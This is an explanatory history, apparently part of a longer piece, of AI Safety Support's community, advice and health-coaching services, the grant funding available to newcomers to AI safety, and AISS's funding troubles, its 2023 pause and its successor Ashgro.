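The chat group, AI Alignment Slack, needed much less of anyone's time. Andrei Alexandru created it and AISS helped it grow. One channel paired its members with a new conversation partner every month, though it is unknown how many of the pairs met. Other channels were for finding study partners, applying to graduate school or discussing a particular subfield. When AISS paused, Hepburn saw no need to close the group because moderating it had been little work, but hoped that somebody else would take it over. In 2026 AISafety.com's list of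 groups, *In-person AI safety communities*, described it as the biggest real-time online community for people interested in AI safety and rated it "very active". Linsefors also recommends it in *Lots of Links* for finding job openings.

### Mentors and loneliness in Australia and New Zealand

A 2024 survey covered many of the same needs. The head of an organisation that supports AI safety careers in Australia and New Zealand asked 37 people there how strongly various barriers had held them back. Seventeen respondents already worked in AI safety, and the other 20 hoped to.

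Respondents rated lack of mentorship 3.03 out of 5 on average, second only to a lack of well-paid local jobs at 3.11. The 21 people in or aiming for technical work rated it higher than any other problem, at 3.3. Among the 13 in governance and policy, it came seventh, at 2.62, behind jobs, money and uncertainty about how much they still had to learn. Technical respondents also rated a lack of feedback on their work higher, at 2.5 against 1.23 for the governance and policy group. The exact order means little with groups this small, but the gap on feedback is wide.

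Of the 36 people who answered a question about loneliness, 24 said they felt lonely sometimes or often, and two said always. Yet the average rating for a lack of local networks was only 2.33, and for a lack of collaborators 2.06. Many of these people apparently felt lonely but didn't see it as a major obstacle to their careers, which is a reason to take the wish for company seriously in its own right.

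The two surveys are too different to show whether things had improved since 2021. AISS asked people all over the world an open question, and many of them were new to the subject. The later survey used a fixed list in two countries far from the main research centres, and nearly half of its respondents already had jobs in the field. Its results do suggest that people still need mentors and company after they get such a job.

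### Help with executive function and health

The respondent who asked for a cure for executive function issues got links to two coaching services, one for productivity and one from the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches reasoning skills. A third link led to Shay Gestal, a health coach who worked with people in AI safety. Linsefors did not suggest seeing a doctor, the obvious first step for anyone who suspected an attention disorder.

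Gestal's sessions were free, and in December 2021 a donation to AISS let Gestal offer many more to anyone working on AI safety. They covered sleep, stress, focus, motivation, diet, exercise and ergonomics. Gestal described the coaching as help with setting health goals and keeping to them, not as medical diagnosis or treatment.

The only public record of people using the coaching seems to be testimonials. One client had suffered from fatigue and joint problems for about two years and made almost no progress with doctors before working with Gestal. On AI Safety Support's fundraising page, *AISS Health Coaching*, a donor credited the coaching with helping to end frequent anxiety attacks about AI that lasted for days at a time. Nobody has published how many people Gestal coached or how many of them found it unhelpful.

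A group of peers might be enough for people who mainly need someone to notice whether they have done any work. *Join ASAP (AI Safety Accountability Programme)* invited people hoping to enter the field to post regular progress reports in a shared Slack channel, with optional weekly calls. Its organiser expected it to be most useful to people who weren't surrounded by others working on AI safety, and planned to split members into smaller groups if more than about six joined, because people feel less accountable in a crowd.

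### Personal advice

One respondent wanted to know how to get into AI safety. Linsefors replied that it depended on where they were starting from, and offered to talk with them. This was probably the best answer available, since a philosophy student and a software engineer need quite different advice.

Hepburn was already giving such advice in regular calls, and changed it with experience. Hepburn used to tell people to apply to the Long-Term Future Fund, but they kept putting it off, so Hepburn began telling them to draft an application instead, which at least made them read the form. Talking to applicants for a job AISS had advertised, Hepburn also found that some had left out their best evidence, a mistake that a reading list wouldn't have helped them notice. One had written about belonging to a group but hadn't mentioned founding it.

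AI Safety Support (AISS) later had a coach for these calls too. The coach encouraged people to set a low bar for booking one and offered help with decisions such as whether to go to graduate school or which of two positions to take. AISS does not appear to have published a count of its calls or tracked the callers' careers.

After the pause, AI Safety Quest took on some of this work. It offers individual "navigation calls", help with forming a team to study or work, and virtual office hours. It is a small operation and had raised $5,100 on its fundraising page. A recruitment notice, *Peer Advisor at AI Safety Quest*, asked volunteers to hold one to four 30-minute calls a week. A busy volunteer could therefore see more people than Hepburn did, though perhaps with less experience.

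By then much more advice was available. Robertson and Elverlin (2025) announced a list of free services in *14+ AI Safety Advisors You Can Speak to* because many people who wanted to work on AI safety didn't know about the services. In March 2026 the list, *Advisors*, had 19 active entries, including AI Safety Quest. Some were only for particular groups, such as management consultants or people seeking government jobs in Britain. Respondents in Australia and New Zealand had already rated access to career advice among their smallest problems, at 1.75 out of 5, so advice was apparently much easier to find than a mentor.

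People still wanted such support in 2026. *Learnings from a viral LinkedIn post* recounts how a former Google employee appealed on LinkedIn that May to technology workers who had lost their jobs, and received 27 calls within 24 hours.

Arkose, the best-documented advice service, held individual calls with 311 experienced machine learning professionals between December 2023 and June 2025. It found many of them by emailing people who had published at leading conferences. Just over half gave feedback straight after their first call, and 78% of those said the call had sped up their involvement in AI safety. Even if everyone who gave no feedback gained nothing, that is about 40% of the total, a good result for a single conversation, though it doesn't measure what people went on to do. Arkose closed in 2025 because it could not find funding. Funders gave it little or no feedback, so its staff could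 only guess why it wasn't funded.

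## Requests for an income, and AI Safety Support's own funding

One respondent wished for "not needing a day job". Another wanted decent pay and job security, and to see the results of their work. Linsefors told the first respondent to apply for a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), Survival and Flourishing or the Center on Long-Term Risk Fund. Another option was CEEALAR, a residence in Blackpool, England, which offered free housing and food to people working or studying within effective altruism. This movement tries to do as much good as possible, and AI safety is one of its main concerns.

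Linsefors answered the second respondent more bluntly, saying that junior researchers generally had no job security and calling this "not great". Linsefors advised anyone who wanted financial security to build a well-paid career, then use the savings to pay a salary to their future self or to another AI safety researcher. Linsefors also said that nobody could promise visible results, because any project might be a dead end, and advised people who would be unhappy about that not to do research.

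People who follow the advice to earn money first don't need anyone to approve an application, but how well it works depends on how much they can save. Someone who saves half their take-home pay can afford a year of research after a year of work, while someone who saves a quarter has to work for three years first. The advice therefore suited a well-paid software engineer much better than a student or a person in a low-wage country.

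### The chances of getting a grant

In 2021 the LTFF was a realistic option for a beginner. Bergal and colleagues gave an acceptance rate of 54% for the second half of that year, but this excluded applications rejected without a full evaluation (desk rejections), so a newcomer's chance was lower. The fund made 34 grants in that period and received about 35 applications a month, which suggests that it funded roughly one applicant in six, although some were still waiting for a decision at the end of the year. Over the next 16 months, the fund accepted 50% of applications excluding desk rejections and 37% including them, as Bergal, Zhang and colleagues reported in *April 2023* (2023).

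Some of the successful applicants were beginners. In mid-2021 the fund gave Andrei Alexandru, who had created the AI Alignment Slack, $27,645 for a master's degree in machine learning. Evan Hubinger, who evaluated the application, wrote in the fund's report that Alexandru was not yet very knowledgeable or experienced. Hubinger generally favoured paying committed people to learn (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, 2021, *July 2021*). Later that year a recent physics graduate received $4,800 for three months' work on how quickly AI might advance.

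The Long-Term Future Fund commonly offered new grantees about 70% of what they could expect to earn in industry, according to a discussion under its *Long Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations* (2023). One commenter wondered why it didn't benchmark against academic salaries instead. Oliver Habryka, one of the fund's managers, also thought self-employed people should get 20 to 40% more than employees to cover health insurance, taxes and administration.

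Grants offered little security, though, since most grants to individuals lasted three months to a year. Hepburn knew someone who had received a year's funding for a project, applied for a second year and was rejected. Hepburn compared this to being fired by a manager the person had never met.

It is also unclear how often these grants led to careers. When readers asked in 2023 what people were doing several years after a grant for learning new skills, a fund manager said there was little data because the fund had only recently begun making many such grants. Informal internal checks suggested that the grants often helped. But Linch and calebp (2023), in their appeal for donations, *LTFF and EAIF are unusually funding-constrained right now*, acknowledged that small grants might encourage a culture of grant-seeking among talented people who would do more good in technology, policy or academia.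 For some respondents, Linsefors's advice to get a well-paid job may have been better than the advice to apply for a grant.

### What a rejection meant

Hepburn worried that people would read too much into a rejection. In *The Application is not the Applicant*, published in January 2022, Hepburn argued that reviewers can tolerate rejecting a good candidate but not accepting a bad one. They are also short of time, so they look for reasons to reject. A rejection is therefore weak evidence that someone is unsuited to the work, though it may be good evidence that the application was poor. Hepburn suggested that applicants read guides written for reviewers instead of guides written for applicants, and assume that the reviewer will not look up anything unclear.

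This fits a job with one vacancy better than a fund making dozens of speculative grants, where a few disappointing results are expected. But the practical advice holds in both cases, especially since the LTFF generally gave rejected applicants no feedback. Other organisations did much the same. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* criticises many for sending every rejected applicant the same letter, however close they came, and warns that this may drive motivated people out of the field.

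Rejections can also mislead other potential applicants. Hepburn said a fund might turn down a project hoping that somebody would propose a better version. A person who was planning one might then hear about the rejection, conclude that funders aren't interested and never apply.

### Funding for newcomers by 2026

The LTFF closed in 2026, after making more than 820 grants worth almost $35 million since 2017. Its outgoing managers wanted to do other work, and some grants, including grants to individuals, created legal complications for their parent organisation. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* also notes that there were few similar funds in 2017, but that several other funders now make many grants, including some for career changes.

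About three quarters of the remaining $3.7 million was to go to existing applicants and similar projects, mainly through Lightcone Commons, a platform where several donors fund projects together. Individuals can apply there, and the first round was expected to give out $15 million to $25 million, compared with about $12 million paid out by the LTFF in the 16 months to April 2023. Most of the new money may go to organisations, however, so a beginner's chances may not have risen as much as the total.

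The other quarter was to help start the Transformative AI Fund, which also accepts applications from individuals at any time. EA Funds, which runs it, expects most grants to be below $150,000. It thinks the field already has many ways to find and train people but too few new organisations that could employ them, so the fund is looking above all for people who want to start something. In 2026 it is a good place to apply for someone with a plan for a small pilot project, but someone who wants a paid year of study would probably do better with a fellowship that pays a stipend.

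Neither announcement gives an acceptance rate to compare with the 54% from 2021. Job security has improved less visibly than the supply of grants, and a lack of well-paid jobs was still the top barrier in the 2024 survey of Australia and New Zealand.

### AI Safety Support as an applicant

AI Safety Support (AISS) needed funding too, like the people it was advising. It appealed for donations in its November 2020 announcement because neither founder could do the work while holding another job. Most of the people they helped were students with little or no income, so AISS could hardly charge them. The founders had also been expecting a fairly large donation, but it was delayed indefinitely.

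AI Safety Support (AISS) had its first big funding success in early 2021, when the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $200,000 for it in the *SFF-2021-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021). The software entrepreneur Jaan Tallinn was to provide the money, and Rethink Charity was to receive it on AISS's behalf. Six recommenders had estimated how much good additional money would do at each organisation, and the donors had decided how much to trust each recommender. This method favours projects that at least one recommender is excited about, so the recommendation doesn't show that all six rated AISS highly.

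The same round included recommendations of $675,000 for the LTFF and a total of $82,000 for CEEALAR. Several possible sources of support for newcomers therefore depended partly on the same few donors, and a bad year for those donors could affect all of these sources at once.

The announcement warned that some grants might fall through. But the EA Forum topic page on AISS lists the $200,000 as received, and Hepburn later named the Survival and Flourishing Fund as a past funder.

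In its July 2021 round, the LTFF gave AISS $25,000 for six months of Hepburn's salary. Hubinger wrote that the organisation had an "unclear future" and that the grant would support Hepburn whatever happened to AISS. Hepburn expected to need a day job without the money. Bergal and colleagues did not explain why AISS's future was unclear so soon after the $200,000 recommendation. The larger grant may not have arrived yet, or the doubts may have been more about staffing than money.

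Linsefors left that year. In a comment under *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights*, Linsefors described having to leave "under pretty bad circumstances" and said that nobody working for AISS was at fault, but gave no further details.

A third grant, of $200,000, was supposed to come from the FTX Future Fund in 2022. According to the EA Forum page, AISS had received it by July, but the page cites only the Future Fund's own list of grants, which doesn't prove that the money arrived. FTX collapsed that November. Hepburn didn't mention the Future Fund when later recalling who had funded AISS, but was discussing the other two funders at the time and may not have meant to give a full list. It is uncertain whether AISS was paid, and whether it had to return anything. Without this grant, the known total is $225,000 plus whatever small donors gave, a modest sum for an organisation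 that lasted three years.

### The pause in July 2023

By 2023 AISS needed more funding. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had turned it down in a later round, which Hepburn thought was fair given how many promising new projects had appeared. AISS had also applied to the LTFF again, but ran out of money while waiting for an answer.

During the wait, Hepburn spoke to someone who could have personally funded AISS for a year. This person hesitated mainly because the LTFF had not yet decided. They assumed the fund had plenty of money, so it must have some concern about AISS that they didn't know about.

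Hepburn announced an indefinite pause on 30 July 2023, when AISS had already been inactive for a while. Hepburn cited a lack of funding as one of the reasons, but was explicitly not looking for offers. When asked in the comments whether the cause was burnout or money, Hepburn said it was both.

A few days after the announcement, Hepburn learned that the delay was due to the LTFF being short of money. Hepburn reasoned that the fund would already have rejected AISS if the application had fallen below its usual standard, so the long silence was a mildly good sign and the donor had drawn the wrong conclusion from it. If Hepburn had known sooner, the donor could have heard the real reason and might have helped AISS, the LTFF or both.

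One commenter believed that AISS had shut down entirely because of a lack of funding, and that it would be hard to restart because unpaid people quit and move on. Hepburn gave a related but more complicated account. Hepburn lost a lot of sleep over the grant application and agonised over when a follow-up email would seem pushy to the person deciding on Hepburn's job. Not wanting to be an applicant again was a core part of the decision to close. A grant in July would not have changed that decision, because Hepburn had already decided not to continue beyond the period it covered. An earlier grant might have prevented some of the strain, or at least given AISS a year to find someone else to run it.

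### The Long-Term Future Fund's side

The fund's figures support Hepburn's explanation, although its report does not mention AISS. On 3 July 2023 the fund had $992,870 in reserve and was spending about $1 million a month. It had put on hold the weakest 40% or so of the grants that met its standard. Bergal and colleagues reported that monthly applications had grown from 35 in late 2021 to 90 in early 2023.

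The fund was slow for several other reasons. It had replaced fixed application rounds with rolling applications in 2021. Asya Bergal, its departing chair, explained in *Reflections on my time on the Long Term Future Fund* that the fund couldn't count on its managers to work reliable hours or keep track of deadlines, and that rolling applications had made this worse. The collapse of FTX then brought more applications and made each decision harder.

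The Long-Term Future Fund also communicated poorly. Someone who had applied in late April commented under the fund's report that it had not answered two emails over four months. A fund manager apologised and said the fund had missed them. Because the fund sometimes failed to reply, Hepburn's inference that silence meant a good application is plausible but not certain.

On 29 August, a month after Hepburn's announcement, Linch and calebp made a public appeal. They wanted to spend $6.2 million over six months but expected to receive only $2.1 million. By 13 September the fund had raised about $1.1 million, which became $3.3 million after Open Philanthropy matched each dollar with two more. The worst of the shortage had eased within seven weeks of the pause. An earlier appeal would probably have helped applicants such as AISS, who were waiting without knowing why.

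Hepburn later proposed changes to grantmaking, based on the idea that certainty matters more than speed. In Hepburn's view, it is better to promise an answer in 90 days and give it in 85 than to promise 30 and take 35. Funds would return to fixed rounds, collect donations and applications over the same period, and then announce how much more money they had needed. They would also treat renewals differently from first applications.

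A grantmaker objected that some of the most valuable grants need very quick decisions while others take a long time to evaluate, so a single schedule would serve both badly. Hepburn agreed that the trade-off was real, but thought separate funds should handle the two kinds. By 2026 the field had moved a little in that direction. Lightcone Commons planned a round about every three months, while the Transformative AI Fund accepted applications continuously. The Transformative AI Fund declined to promise a response time until it could meet one, and planned to publish figures on its performance each quarter.

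### Fiscal sponsorship and Ashgro

AI Safety Support Ltd, the Australian charity behind AISS, remained open despite the pause. It also supported several other projects, and Hepburn said this would continue. One person who thanked Hepburn under the announcement had used the charity's fiscal sponsorship, an arrangement in which a registered charity receives and administers money for a project that has no legal entity of its own.

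Hepburn's next organisation, Ashgro, specialises in this service. Some funders give only to US public charities, and setting one up is slow and expensive for a small team. Ashgro is a US public charity, so it can accept grants on a team's behalf. It also handles the team's accounts, expenses and staff administration, as described in its *We help AI safety projects focus on AI safety*. Its clients have included the research organisation Timaeus and AISafety.info, a site that answers questions about AI safety. Ashgro also considers individual researchers, and could spare them some of the paperwork of working alone, but they must already have a grant, so it can't help people who are still looking for their first income.

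Ashgro has handled far more money than the known grants to AISS. Its revenue was $2.1 million in 2023, when it had three employees, according to Intellispect, a site that summarises American tax filings. Grantable, a similar site, lists $4.2 million for 2024. Much of this is presumably money for the sponsored projects, so comparing it with AISS's grants would overstate the funding for Ashgro's own work. Charity Navigator now lists Ashgro's charity number and mission under the name Sangro Inc, which suggests that Ashgro has been renamed.

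Fiscal sponsors usually keep a small percentage of the money they administer. If Ashgro does too, its income grows with the number and size of its clients' grants, and it depends much less than AISS did on whether one funder renews a grant.
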